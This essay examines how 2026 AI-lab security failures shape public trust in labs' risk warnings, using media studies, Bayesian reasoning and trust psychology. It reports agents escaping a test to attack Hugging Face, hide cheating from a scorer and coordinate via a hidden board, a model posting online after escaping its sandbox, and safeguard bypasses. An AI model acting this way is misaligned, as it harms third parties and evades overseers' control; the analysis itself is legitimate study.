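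Kim and Jung compared the topics with 22 risks from earlier research, such as misuse and cybersecurity. They used software to convert each risk's definition and each topic's text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then measured the similarity of two lists, A and B, by the cosine of the angle between them, A·B / (‖A‖‖B‖), which is near 1 for texts that match closely and near 0 for unrelated texts. They treated scores below 0.5 as too weak to count.

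In the articles, cybersecurity scored highest (0.576), followed by misuse (0.558) and industry disruption (0.518). In the comments, only misuse (0.507) and industry disruption (0.506) reached 0.5. The commenters' top five included job losses and leaks of sensitive information but not cybersecurity. The largest topic in the comments was short selling, a way of betting that a share price will fall, which commenters blamed for the troubles of Korean chip companies. Kim and Jung concluded that the media amplified risks but that the effect mostly stayed within the media.

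This result would count against the expectation that a security failure alarms readers, but it is fragile. Averaged over all topics, cybersecurity scored higher in the comments (0.360) than in the articles (0.257), although both were below the threshold. Similar wording is also a poor measure of worry, and commenters on news sites are responding to what editors chose to publish. The sample ended two years before any lab disclosed that its models had broken into another company.

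In *Media amplification under the floodlight*, Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025) studied how often an event stands out from routine alarming news. Earlier researchers had usually picked a famous event and counted the stories about it, which can make the event look more important than it was. Bryce and colleagues instead gathered 271,854 American articles from January 2000 to July 2021 that used the word "risk" and at least one related word, such as "threat" or "safety". They removed seasonal patterns and long-term trends, then searched for days with abnormally heavy coverage. They counted a story as a signal event if it produced at least two such days within 30 days, with at least 15 related articles on each.

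Only 14 events in more than two decades qualified as signal events, including the Iraq war, Hurricane Katrina and several stages of the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage lasted 40 days on average and ranged from 2 to 169 days. Technology accounted for 6% of risk news and produced one signal event, the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. The big data breaches at Target, Yahoo!, Equifax and Sony got moderate coverage and did not qualify. A large enough story also crowds out others. During the pandemic, risk news grew by 72% overall, but the opioid crisis and women's health got less attention.

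By that standard, most of the labs' failures would not have registered, since a leak of Claude Code's source matters much less to the public than the theft of Equifax's customer records. The Hugging Face break-in is a better candidate because the company's own product did the hacking. But the data end more than a year before ChatGPT launched, when AI was in the news far less. They also count only articles, which doesn't show what readers came to believe.

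The OECD, a policy organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that looks for AI incidents and hazards in the output of a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day (*Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*). For *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), its analysts sorted the reports into 14 themes, including cyberattacks, privacy and child safety, and tracked each theme's share of the coverage. Some themes have been gaining share, some come and go, and some are declining.

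According to the home page of *AIM*, the OECD's AI incident monitor, AI incidents have been getting more media attention but make up a smaller share of all AI news. A lab's failure may therefore get more articles than it would have a few years ago and still be a smaller part of what a reader sees about AI, most of which concerns new products, investments and deals. The OECD acknowledges that the monitor captures only a subset of incidents, so it misses failures that no journalist noticed.

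The failures an audience hears about may also depend on politics. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected 31,252 articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024 and used a language model to identify the harms they described. In the United States, right-leaning outlets gave most weight to malicious actors and misuse, while left-leaning outlets emphasized social, economic and environmental harm. A story about strangers getting hold of a hacking model is closer to what right-leaning outlets emphasized. All fifteen state attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in were Republicans, which may be related, but nobody has yet repeated the analysis on coverage of the events of 2026.

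### The Mythos story, from one source to the White House

Earlier events made the April 2026 story about Mythos easier to tell. Readers already knew from Anthropic's open database that a model with unprecedented cybersecurity risks was coming. When the Claude Code leak followed within days, Fortune (2026) presented it as a second security lapse. Anthropic tried to weaken the signal by describing the leak as a packaging mistake "caused by human error, not a security breach". Then, on April 7, it sent a much stronger signal by announcing that Mythos was too dangerous to release. The European Central Bank soon began warning banks about the model (OECD, *ECB Warns Banks of Cybersecurity Risks from Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*, 2026), before any news of unauthorised access.

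News of a Discord group's weekslong access reached the press through one person, who feared reprisal but gave Bloomberg's Rachel Metz screenshots and a live demonstration. Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026) quotes the main part of Metz's report, in which she called the group "unauthorized users".

Other outlets picked up the story within days and changed it. In The Verge, the subheading of Hart's *Anthropic’s Mythos breach was humiliating* (2026) called Metz's users "hackers", as did the monitor's machine-written summary in the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Surround Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). The word is defensible because the group had used stolen information to find the model, but it suggests an attack, and nobody had attacked anyone. This is a small example of the change of symbols that Kasperson and colleagues considered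 so powerful. The coverage also contained factual errors. The Verge dated the access to April 7, the day of the announcement, while an article in Fortune (2026) put it in February.

Coverage also shifted from the company to the technology. Under the headline *Anthropic reportedly 'lost control' of its most dangerous AI model*, Tom's Guide told ordinary consumers that the breach should worry everyone. Fortune's writer argued that it had exposed a bigger problem for the cybersecurity industry: AI can now find and exploit flaws so quickly that defenders may be helpless. An incident involving lax access had become a story about AI risk, even though Mythos hadn't exploited a flaw in it. The evidence for the danger was still Anthropic's original announcement, which the breach gave journalists a reason to repeat.

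The breach's wider effects are harder to trace. According to the OECD's summary, the breach worried financial institutions, and authorities in the United States, Europe and Australia stepped up their oversight. By the end of April the White House was opposing Anthropic's plan to give more organisations access to Mythos. The OECD's *White House Opposes Anthropic's Expansion of Mythos AI Access* (2026) lists the White House's reasons as possible misuse by hackers or foreign governments and the effect on government operations. The timing suggests that the breach played a part, but officials had been worried since the announcement. Kahn and Forlini attribute the government's change of attitude to what Mythos could do, without citing the breach as a cause.

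Whatever the cause, this was a considerable change for an administration that had taken office intending to dismantle AI rules. In June, President Trump invited the labs to give the government 30 days' access to new models before release, in an order that explicitly created no mandatory licensing. Later that week, the government imposed export controls on Mythos and on Fable, its publicly available counterpart, because Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls two weeks later.

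One of these precautions seems to have had a drawback like the extra reactor restarts after Three Mile Island. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the government had required limits on the models' cybersecurity abilities before they could be released. The American models refused to help Hugging Face in July because of those limits.

### Irony, publicity or warning shot

Most commentary on the 2026 incidents drew one of three lessons: a company known for caution had been careless, the failure was good advertising for the product, or the failure proved the danger was real. None of these articles measured its effect on readers, so the discussion below covers what each lesson implies for someone who accepts it.

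Coverage of Mythos focused mainly on the irony. Hart wrote that Anthropic had spent weeks insisting that the model was too dangerous for the public and had then apparently let it fall into the wrong hands. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* questioned whether a company selling itself as the responsible one could protect its customers' data. This reading lowers trust in the company's ability, and also in its integrity, because its conduct did not match its words. It need not lower belief in the warning. Hart's criticism even depends on the warning, since losing control of a model is humiliating only if it matters who has access to it.

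Irony can turn into disbelief, though. Daring Fireball's headline called Mythos "Supposedly-Super-Dangerous", and Tom's Hardware wondered how good the model really was at preventing breaches. The second doubt is confused, as Tom's Hardware partly conceded, because a model's skill at finding flaws in code does not stop somebody from guessing where the model is kept. Daring Fireball's sarcasm has slightly more support, since strangers had the model for two weeks and nobody reported any harm. But those strangers did not want to attack anyone, so the lack of reported harm shows little about what the model would do for attackers.

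The view that reports of such incidents are publicity became prominent in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Kahn and Forlini observed that a company that says its model hacked another firm unaided is making "an alarming admission and a subtle brag". People on Bluesky were blunter, and one told Platformer's writer that reports of the models' behaviour were "basically a marketing pitch" from a company that depends on investment.

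The writer called this ridiculous. OpenAI had lost control of its models, the models had hacked one of its partners, the company had not noticed for days, and law enforcement had become involved. He compared the suspicion to the claim that climate scientists are in it for the money. He also considered a stronger version, in which OpenAI did not plan the incident but gained by presenting a security failure as proof of extraordinary capability, and doubted that any such gain could outweigh the risk of having a model that can't be controlled and might attack other companies. (He disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI that issues similar warnings.)

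His reply refutes the idea that OpenAI staged the break-in. The dates also support him, since Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility, and a company planning an advertisement would be unlikely to let the victim announce it first. A stronger suspicion remains, because OpenAI could have regretted the incident and still described it in the most flattering terms available. Answering that suspicion takes evidence from outside OpenAI, and some of the evidence in this case did come from outside.

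The publicity reading is the only one of these that clearly lowers both trust in the company and belief in the warning. A person who accepts it thinks that the lab is deceiving the public and that the danger is largely sales talk. People are also hard to talk out of it, because it fits any outcome. They can say the lab was exaggerating if nothing goes wrong and showing off if something does. Platformer's writer saw two other dismissals on Bluesky, that an AI agent has no intentions of its own and that the models were only imitating hacker stories in their training data. These make the danger seem smaller without questioning the lab's honesty. He thought all three dismissals encouraged people to stop thinking about AI.

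Others instead read the incident as a warning shot. Before July, some AI security experts had told Fortune that it would take a "Three Mile Island for AI" to make governments act. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, doubted that the Hugging Face attack alone would bring regulation, but thought that together with Mythos it provided enough data points to show where the technology was heading. Other safety experts pointed to OpenAI's safety policy, which classes a model as a critical risk if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI promises to halt further development of such a model until adequate safeguards exist. Platformer's writer asked OpenAI whether its models now met that description and got no answer.

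People who accept this reading trust the lab less and believe the warning more. In their letter, for example, the attorneys general called the incident "unprecedented and alarming" and blamed OpenAI for releasing an experimental system "without reasonable controls or oversight". The reading also leads most directly to support for action, and on the same day in August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee called Altman in for a briefing. This reading fits some failures much better than others. OpenAI's models did things nobody had asked them to do, which is direct evidence about the models, whereas the Mythos breach was mainly evidence about Anthropic's security.

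Some people who were alarmed did not want tighter rules. Within a week of OpenAI's disclosure, the chip maker Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to promote open AI tools for defending software, citing Hugging Face's trouble with the closed American models. Platformer's writer saw the alliance mostly as a lobbying effort. The 2022 review of the framework describes social media users doing the same, attaching their own interests to a risk that others are already discussing.

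### Why this one landed

Earlier autonomous break-ins made surprisingly little impression, though they might seem to be clear warnings. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an article in the newsletter Digital Spirits, lists several. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Chinese state hackers had used Claude Code to automate 80 to 90% of the work in successful attacks. Between December 2025 and February 2026, somebody used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. In April, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos had escaped its test environment and posted on public web pages without being told to. On July 1, the security company Sysdig described a ransomware operation that seemed to run entirely on AI.

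The writer suspects that some incidents drew more attention because of how they were presented. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic told the public that their incidents mattered, and people listened because the labs have authority. But Anthropic had mentioned the Mythos escape inside a 244-page document, the details of the Mexican thefts came from little-known security firms, and only a few specialist outlets covered the ransomware.

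The Chinese hacking case fits less well. Anthropic publicised it and newspapers put it on their front pages, but within a month the urgency had gone. A lab's emphasis may get a story noticed without sustaining attention. The Hugging Face attack had other advantages as a news story. Its victim was named and spoke to the press, and no human criminal or foreign government had directed the models, so the blame fell on OpenAI and the technology. OpenAI's model had also reportedly exploited a previously unknown software flaw, which may have made the attack look more serious to officials.

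If the suspicion is even partly right, the labs are in an awkward position. If they emphasize an incident, they risk being accused of advertising. If they mention it only deep in a long technical document, as Anthropic did with the Mythos escape, the public may not hear the warning, and anyone who finds it later can accuse them of hiding it.

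## Should a security failure make a reasonable person believe the next warning less?

Someone who has seen the same break-in described as carelessness, as advertising and as a warning shot still has to decide how worried to be. Bayes' theorem, a basic result in probability, gives a rule for how far a piece of evidence should move a person's belief. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio of the warning

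In symbols, with D for "the danger is real" and W for "the lab warns of it":

P(D | W) / P(not D | W) = [P(D) / P(not D)] × [P(W | D) / P(W | not D)]

P(D) is the probability a person gives to the danger before hearing the warning. Dividing it by the probability that there is no danger gives the prior odds, so a 30% chance is odds of 3:7. P(W | D) is the probability that the lab would issue this warning if the danger were real, and P(W | not D) is the probability that it would issue the same warning if the danger were not real. The likelihood ratio is P(W | D) divided by P(W | not D). Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, point out that evidence with a ratio of one does not change belief. If a lab would issue the same warning whether or not the danger were real, the warning therefore gives listeners no information about the danger, even if the lab's chief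 executive is sincere.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured these probabilities for any lab. Suppose a person thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI danger is real. She believes the lab would warn about it with 80% probability if it is real and 20% if it isn't. A warning is then four times as likely if the danger is real, so hearing one raises her odds from 3:7 to 12:7, which is a probability of about 63%.

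Suppose the lab then has a security failure, and she now puts the probability that it would warn needlessly at 0.4. The ratio drops to 2, so the next warning raises her odds only to 6:7, or 46%. If the failure is evidence only about the lab, she should therefore believe the next warning less.

But there is a floor. Even if she decides that the lab would be equally likely to warn in either case, the ratio is 1 and she stays at 30%. She could go lower only if she thought the lab more likely to warn when there was no danger, which would be a peculiar lab. Lawyers meet the same problem with witnesses. In *Modelling Competing Legal Arguments using Bayesian Model Comparison and Averaging* (2019), testimony from a discredited source has little or no effect on belief, and it does not count as evidence for the opposite. People who write off Anthropic altogether should go back to what they would have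 thought without Anthropic. (If the lab's earlier warnings contributed to the 30%, that contribution should shrink too.)

### When the failure is evidence about the danger

When a model breaks into another company, the break-in is also evidence about how dangerous models are. Suppose such a break-in is twice as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. It then has a likelihood ratio of 2, which is multiplied by the warning's own ratio. A misconfigured website is about equally likely either way, so its ratio is near 1 and does not offset the loss of belief in the warning.

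| What has happened | Ratio of the warning | Ratio of the failure | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, no failure | 4 | none | 12:7 | 63% |
| Warning after a misconfigured website | 2 | 1 | 6:7 | 46% |
| Warning after a break-in twice as likely if the danger is real | 2 | 2 | 12:7 | 63% |
| Warning after a break-in five times as likely if the danger is real | 2 | 5 | 30:7 | 81% |

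A failure lowers belief overall only if its own ratio is smaller than the factor by which it weakens the warning, which is 2 in this example. If the failure's ratio is 5, she could ignore the lab's warning entirely and still reach odds of 15:7, or 68%, which is higher than the 63% she reached when she trusted a lab with a clean record.

Hahn and colleagues simplify their model by assuming that a source's reliability doesn't depend on whether its claim is true. This makes sense for a newspaper reporting on a new drug, because a dangerous drug doesn't make the newspaper less accurate. But for AI labs the two are connected. If advanced models are hard to control, labs that build them will lose control of them more often, and the danger they warned about will make them look incompetent.

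### How much more likely was the break-in?

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, would put the ratio for the Hugging Face break-in close to 1. In the institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she blames OpenAI for neglecting basic engineering practices that would have prevented it. She adds that OpenAI benefits from talk of autonomous machines, because it excuses the negligence and makes the product look unstoppable. On this view, a careless lab would have had the same accident even if AI were quite manageable.

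University of Surrey's *Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions over how frontier models are trained* reports that Anthropic had been building training environments faster than it could check them, and that more than 10% turned out to be flawed. The commentary objects to describing the resulting behaviour as intentional, when the machine was "doing exactly what it was optimised to do".

Khlaaf is right about the negligence, which OpenAI's own account largely confirms. Negligence explains how the models could get out, but not why they then attacked somebody. A chatbot from 2023 would not have done that in the same badly built test. An expert interviewed for Scientific American said that the models had become powerful enough for mistakes in testing to affect real systems. The accident required both a careless lab and a capable model that would take the opportunity, and the warnings are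 largely about such models.

The danger also doesn't depend on a machine wanting anything. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, grants that the models were taking a hacking test with some of their guardrails off, but replies that safety researchers had always used "misalignment" to mean an AI doing what it was told in a way nobody intended. Some sceptics had argued that language models only imitate human text and so would not pursue goals of their own. Other people had predicted that training models to complete long tasks would make them pursue success in ways their makers did not want. The break-in was more likely on the second view than on the first, so the likelihood ratio is above 1. The post also concedes that people already knew that models cheat on tests and can hack. Someone who had taken both facts into account should change their mind less than someone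 who had not.

The best outside evidence came in late August in a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, summarised in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). About 1,200 agents had used the hidden message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could hide their cheating from it. Most news reports had described an attempt to steal the test's answers, but the agents could already produce answers.

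Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident was far more severe than she had expected. Compared with the cheating of six months earlier, it felt to her "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her surprise is more informative than her alarm, because she was already worried about AI and knew about the earlier cheating, yet still had to revise her view. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. That view comes close to directly contradicting Khlaaf's position.

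Some evidence also supports the other side. OpenAI found that the agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time to spend on a task that might be impossible. Most people don't use a chatbot that way, so the break-in is weaker evidence about everyday products than about the long, unsupervised work the labs are now selling.

Anthropic's break-ins deserve a lower ratio than OpenAI's. In SecureWorld's *Second Lab, Same Failure*, a commentator named Hogue-Spears says that OpenAI's models "picked a lock" while Anthropic's found the door open. According to Anthropic, they then got into the real companies by simple means such as exploiting weak passwords. The open connection accounts for a good deal of that. It accounts less well for Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked the same company in four separate runs. In each of them the model's written reasoning eventually recognised that the target was real,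 and in none did it stop for that reason. (Anthropic has since warned against inferring too confidently what a model believes from what it writes.)

The ratio also depends on which danger the warning describes. Hundreds of agents cooperating without permission is directly relevant to Amodei's forecast about a swarm taking over the internet. Strangers guessing where Mythos was kept is relevant to misuse by outsiders, which Tom's Guide suggested might be the biggest risk, but hardly relevant to models escaping by themselves. Neither event should much change anyone's view of whether AI will help somebody make a biological weapon.

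### Which way the lab tends to be wrong

The worked example assumed that a security failure doubles the chance of a needless warning. A document leak gives little reason to assume this, because carelessness with files is weak evidence of how well a company judges its models. A failure justifies discounting the next warning only if it shows that the lab exaggerates or misunderstands its own models.

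Some of the failures of 2026 do show misunderstanding, but the labs erred toward too little alarm. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI still did not know its own role in it and contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Anthropic's July account of its break-ins was more reassuring than the evidence justified, and the company had to correct it.

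A lab that misses trouble is less likely to warn of a real danger, which is a different defect from raising false alarms. Suppose its probability of warning of a real danger falls from 0.8 to 0.6, while its probability of a false alarm stays at 0.2. A warning is then three times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't, down from four times. A listener who thought the danger was 30% likely before the next warning would still think it 56% likely afterward.

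The failure changes the meaning of the lab's silence more than the meaning of its warnings. Before the failure, the ratio for silence was 0.2/0.8, or a quarter, so hearing no warning would have lowered her estimate from 30% to 10%. Afterwards the ratio is 0.4/0.8, or a half, and silence lowers her estimate only to 18%. A reasonable person who learns that a lab can lose track of its own models should therefore discount its reassurances more than its alarms.

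The Mythos breach is the strongest argument for a larger drop in trust, because such loose security might mean that Anthropic did not believe its own warning. But a company that believed its warning could also have guarded the model badly, so the breach only slightly supports the suspicion some people had in April that the warning was marketing.

### Evidence that the lab has chosen

Outsiders usually learn of a break-in because a lab or a victim decides to disclose it, so the known cases are not a representative sample. OpenAI received a lot of thanks for its candour in July. *We have been warned*, a newsletter post, calls this too generous because the break-in had already led to a police report. It adds that California and New York require developers to report internal safety incidents, but that it is unclear whether this break-in would have met either state's threshold. The post on Astral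 Codex Ten asks how many similar incidents outsiders never learned about.

The lab can also choose how much of a known incident others examine. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to study only the events of July 7 to 13, although the trouble had begun in May. OpenAI's own 37-page report left out the prompt its researchers had given the agents. The prompt affects the ratio because an attack is less surprising, and so less alarming, if the instructions invited the agents to use any means. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says that a thorough investigation would need to run the models itself, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data.

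This selection could bias a listener either way. A lab might hide its worst incidents, which would make the danger look smaller than it is, or it might present an ordinary blunder as a sign of the AI's cunning, as Khlaaf suspects. Evidence from someone with different interests helps with both problems. Hugging Face published its own technical account on July 29, four weeks before OpenAI's, and included lines of code and records from its own systems, so readers don't have to rely on OpenAI's word for that part of the story.

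### Counting one incident twice

The table multiplies the ratios, which is correct only if each one measures something new. On September 13, SecurityWeek's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Give Safety Measures* (2026) carried the Associated Press report of Amodei's forecast about a swarm of agents, more than two weeks after the public learned that a swarm of agents had attacked Hugging Face. A reader who became more worried after news of the attack in August, and again after the forecast in September, may have counted the same attack twice.

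The ratio for the later warning should compare how likely the warning was if the danger is real and if it is not, given that the break-in had already happened. Almost any lab would issue a warning after a summer like that. If the probability of a warning is 0.9 when the danger is real and 0.75 when it is not, the ratio is 1.2 instead of the table's 2. The final odds are then 3:7 × 5 × 1.2 = 18:7, or 72%, instead of the table's 81%.

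Readers should discount Amodei's forecast less if he was also drawing on evidence they had not seen, such as the behaviour of unreleased models. He may well have been, but they can't tell how much of the forecast rests on that evidence. Commentary calls for the same caution, since ten alarmed articles about the same attack don't show that there was more than one.

### When the warner's conduct is relevant

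Rejecting a claim because of who makes it is an *ad hominem* argument, and logic textbooks list it as a fallacy. One school of argument theory treats it as a breach of the rules of discussion, which should not change anyone's belief in the conclusion. *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem* reports an experiment on how people change their beliefs, and that theory could not explain the results. People do consider the source, and the Bayesian approach implies that they often should. A blog post called *Bad logic, but good statistics* argues that an unreliable person's statement isn't necessarily false, but is more likely to be.

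Whether the argument is a fallacy depends on whether the listener can check the evidence. A lab's word is useful because it suggests that good evidence exists, so it adds very little once the listener has that evidence and can judge it. If Anthropic sends a programmer a flaw that Mythos found in her software, and she reproduces it on her own machine, Anthropic's source code leak in March gives her no good reason to doubt the flaw. Amodei's forecast about the next six to twelve months can't be checked this way. It rests largely on his judgement and candour, so evidence about his company's judgement and candour is relevant. Even then, only conduct that bears on whether the lab would make such a forecast if it were false should count.

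Most cases fall in between, because listeners hear evidence described but can't easily check it. Hahn and colleagues gave 97 sixth-form students short dialogues in which someone argued, for example, that a drug was safe because experiments had found no side effects. The speaker cited either one experiment or fifty, and had read about them either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from an address at "wowee.com". Both the amount of evidence and the source affected how convincing the students thought the argument should be. Strong evidence also made more difference when the source was reliable, as Bayes' rule predicted. A lab that listeners consider unreliable therefore gains little by making its evidence sound more impressive.

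After a security failure, a lab can gain more by showing that its warning is well supported than by defending its own reliability. *Trust based on bias* quotes the philosopher Douglas Walton's questions for anyone relying on an expert, which include whether the expert is personally reliable, whether other experts agree, and whether the assertion rests on evidence. A security failure affects the answer to the first question, but evidence and other experts can still support the warning, provided those experts are not simply repeating the lab.

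Very few people could judge a technical report on AI agents, even with every transcript. Everyone else has to rely on someone competent, without the lab's interests, to check the evidence. METR and Redwood did that for one week of the Hugging Face attack, at OpenAI's invitation and within dates that OpenAI set. Readers can now accept their findings about that week without trusting OpenAI, but they still have to rely on the company's own account of much of what happened in May and June.

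## Do people discount a messenger who breaks their own rules?

Bayes' rule gives a standard for how much a warner's conduct should matter to a listener, and psychologists have measured how much it does. They usually describe an imaginary person or event to volunteers and ask what they think. The experiments described here deal with nuclear plants, food, climate scientists and social media posts. None involved an AI lab, and some apply to AI labs much better than others.

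### Good and bad news about a nuclear plant

Trust asymmetry is the claim that people lose trust more easily than they gain it. Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, wrote that trust "can be destroyed in an instant by a single mishap or mistake". His evidence came from participants who rated how much each of 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant would raise or lower their trust in its managers. Some items suggested that the plant was well run and others that it was not.

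Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, report a fresh analysis of the ratings, which came from 103 people on a scale from −7 to +7. The average bad item lowered trust by 4.73 points, and the average good item raised it by 3.07. (The partial eta squared, a measure of effect size that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.45. Psychologists usually call anything above 0.14 large.)

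Bad news therefore weighed about one and a half times as much as good news, which is a clear difference but far from an instant loss of all trust. Participants also rated imaginary news items one at a time, so the study did not measure changes in their trust in a real company. The items were not evenly matched either, since falsifying records is extreme, while most people already expect a nuclear plant to keep good records.

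The ranking of the items is more useful for thinking about AI labs than the average. Falsifying records damaged trust most, followed closely by covering up a problem and lying to the government. Poor record keeping did noticeably less harm. A serious accident that staff brought under control was among the least damaging of the bad items, only slightly worse than not giving money to local charities. If people judge labs the same way, OpenAI's year of silence about the 2023 theft from its messaging system would damage trust more than the theft itself. The controlled accident resembles AISI's case, where staff stopped the tests within an hour, but not the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI failed to notice.

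Slovic thought the asymmetry arose partly because bad events are usually definite incidents, such as an accident or a lie, while good ones are vague. He asked how many positive events a day of safe operation at a nuclear plant should count as. AI labs have the same difficulty, because newspapers don't report the days when nothing leaks.

Eiser and White later sorted Slovic's items into single events and general policies, such as careful selection and training of staff. Good policies raised trust by 3.64 points and good events by 2.50, but bad events lowered it more (5.10) than bad policies did (4.35). In a smaller second study, which used a scale from −3 to +3, good policies had about twice the effect of good events, while bad policies and bad events did similar damage. A lab might therefore lose a lot of trust after one break-in and regain little of it through a single good deed.

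### Admirers, critics and the undecided

Bad news may have affected trust in Slovic's managers more than good news did simply because it was bad, or because it confirmed many people's existing dislike of nuclear power. In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) tried to separate these explanations by surveying 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food, which was also unpopular. Overall, negative events again affected trust more than positive ones. But people with clear opinions, for or against, interpreted the events to fit those opinions. Among people with intermediate attitudes, bad news had more effect than good news, as Slovic would have predicted.

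White and Eiser tested this more directly. They wrote six good and six bad events and told participants that these had happened either in the nuclear industry or in the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively. Bad news had more effect than good news for the nuclear industry, but the reverse was true for the pharmaceutical industry.

Studies of real events have found similar results. Eiser and two colleagues surveyed people about nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and surveyed the same people again afterwards. Opposition grew, both to an existing plant about 16 kilometres away and to any new one. But the shift was modest, and people's views before the accident still predicted their later views very well. Trust can also recover faster than the horseback saying suggests. The report *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers* used Eurobarometer opinion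 surveys to follow British trust in the people managing the risks of biotechnology. Trust fell between 1996 and 1999, after a run of bad publicity, and then rose sharply by 2002.

Admirers of Anthropic who read about its models' break-ins will probably notice that the company went looking for them and reported itself, while critics will notice that it had missed them for months. Both facts are true, so each group can keep its opinion of the company. Some of this is reasonable, because people who already know a lot about a company should change their minds less over one more event. The people most likely to behave as Slovic described are those with no settled view, and the labs probably face many of them. If so, a breach would reduce trust in a lab most among the people it has not yet persuaded.

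Trust asymmetry may also help the warnings, because a warning is bad news. Eiser and White describe an experiment by Siegrist and Cvetkovich in which people were more inclined to trust a message that a food colouring was harmful than a message that it was safe. In later experiments by White and others, the message of harm had the greater effect on trust only among people who already disliked colourings. With vitamins, good news tended to have the larger effect. Someone who is already uneasy about AI may therefore believe a lab's warnings more readily than its reassurances, even if they don't much like the lab.

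Most people will only read about a breach, which may affect how they respond to it. Zhu, Yao and Jiang (2023), in *Vulnerability or resilience*, had 138 Chinese students play a game in which they could take a safe 10 yuan or rely on a partner, who might give them 15 or keep more and leave them 8. On a nine-point scale, students' willingness to take the risk in a second round rose by 0.40 points after they learned that the partner had been fair, and fell by 1.32 points after they learned that the partner had been selfish. Another 148 students received descriptions instead of playing through the outcome, and for them good and bad information had effects of about the same size.

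By analogy, Hugging Face's staff would lose more trust in OpenAI than newspaper readers would, but the evidence for this is thin. The first study had only about 35 students per condition and used simulated partners, and the difference between good and bad outcomes barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.050).

### Why people dislike hypocrites

When a safety-focused lab has a security failure, it can also be accused of hypocrisy because, unlike Slovic's plant managers, it has preached to others. Jordan, Sommers and colleagues argued in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017) that people dislike hypocrites because they send a false signal. Someone who condemns cheating gives the impression of being honest, so listeners who learn that the person cheats feel tricked.

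The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes five online studies of how people judge hypocrites. The first had 619 participants and used four stories, about an athlete taking drugs, a student cheating on a take-home exam, an employee missing a deadline and a hiker who was unfaithful. A character who condemned the behaviour made a better impression, but only when participants knew nothing about how that character behaved. In the second study, condemning an act improved a character's reputation more than saying "I don't do that". The third compared two people who illegally downloaded music. Participants thought worse of the hypocrite who condemned downloading than of the liar who denied doing it.

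The fourth study introduced "honest hypocrites", who condemn an act but admit that they sometimes commit it. Participants judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing and said nothing about it. In the fifth study, the hypocrite confessed to a different but equally serious misdeed, and participants did not forgive the hypocrisy.

Anthropic looks like an honest hypocrite, since it openly describes building the technology it fears as a bet. If the results carry over, people should hold that contradiction against Anthropic less than they would if the company had hidden it. But the fifth study suggests that this admission would do little to soften judgments of other failings, such as leaving its plans in an open database. The honest hypocrites also admitted their behaviour without being caught, whereas a lab usually admits a security failure after it has happened, so experiments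 on apologies are a better guide to those admissions.

The studies also measured only how trustworthy and likeable participants found a character and how likely they thought the character was to misbehave. Participants were not asked whether cheating was wrong, and a cheat's speech against cheating would probably not have changed their minds about that. A listener could likewise dislike a lab for its hypocrisy and still believe its forecast.

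### The climate scientist's heating bill

Climate researchers are a closer comparison, because they contribute to the danger they warn about. In *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (2019), Attari, Krantz and Weber tested how a researcher's own energy use affects an audience. They recruited 3,646 Americans online and asked each to imagine a talk by a leading climate researcher. He advised the audience to fly less, use less energy at home and take public transport, and recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. An audience member then asked how much energy he used at home. Half the participants read that he had a modest house and a low bill. The other half read that he had a large house and a high bill, and had not switched to green electricity or bought efficient appliances.

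The answer changed his credibility a great deal. On a scale from −1 to +1, built from six questions about his sincerity, authority and advice, the frugal researcher scored +0.51 and the extravagant one +0.07. The second score is close to neutral, so the audience stopped believing the extravagant researcher but did not quite disbelieve him. A 2016 study by the same three researchers had found almost the same scores, +0.55 and 0.00. Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016), which announced that earlier study, concluded that scientists should practise what they preach.

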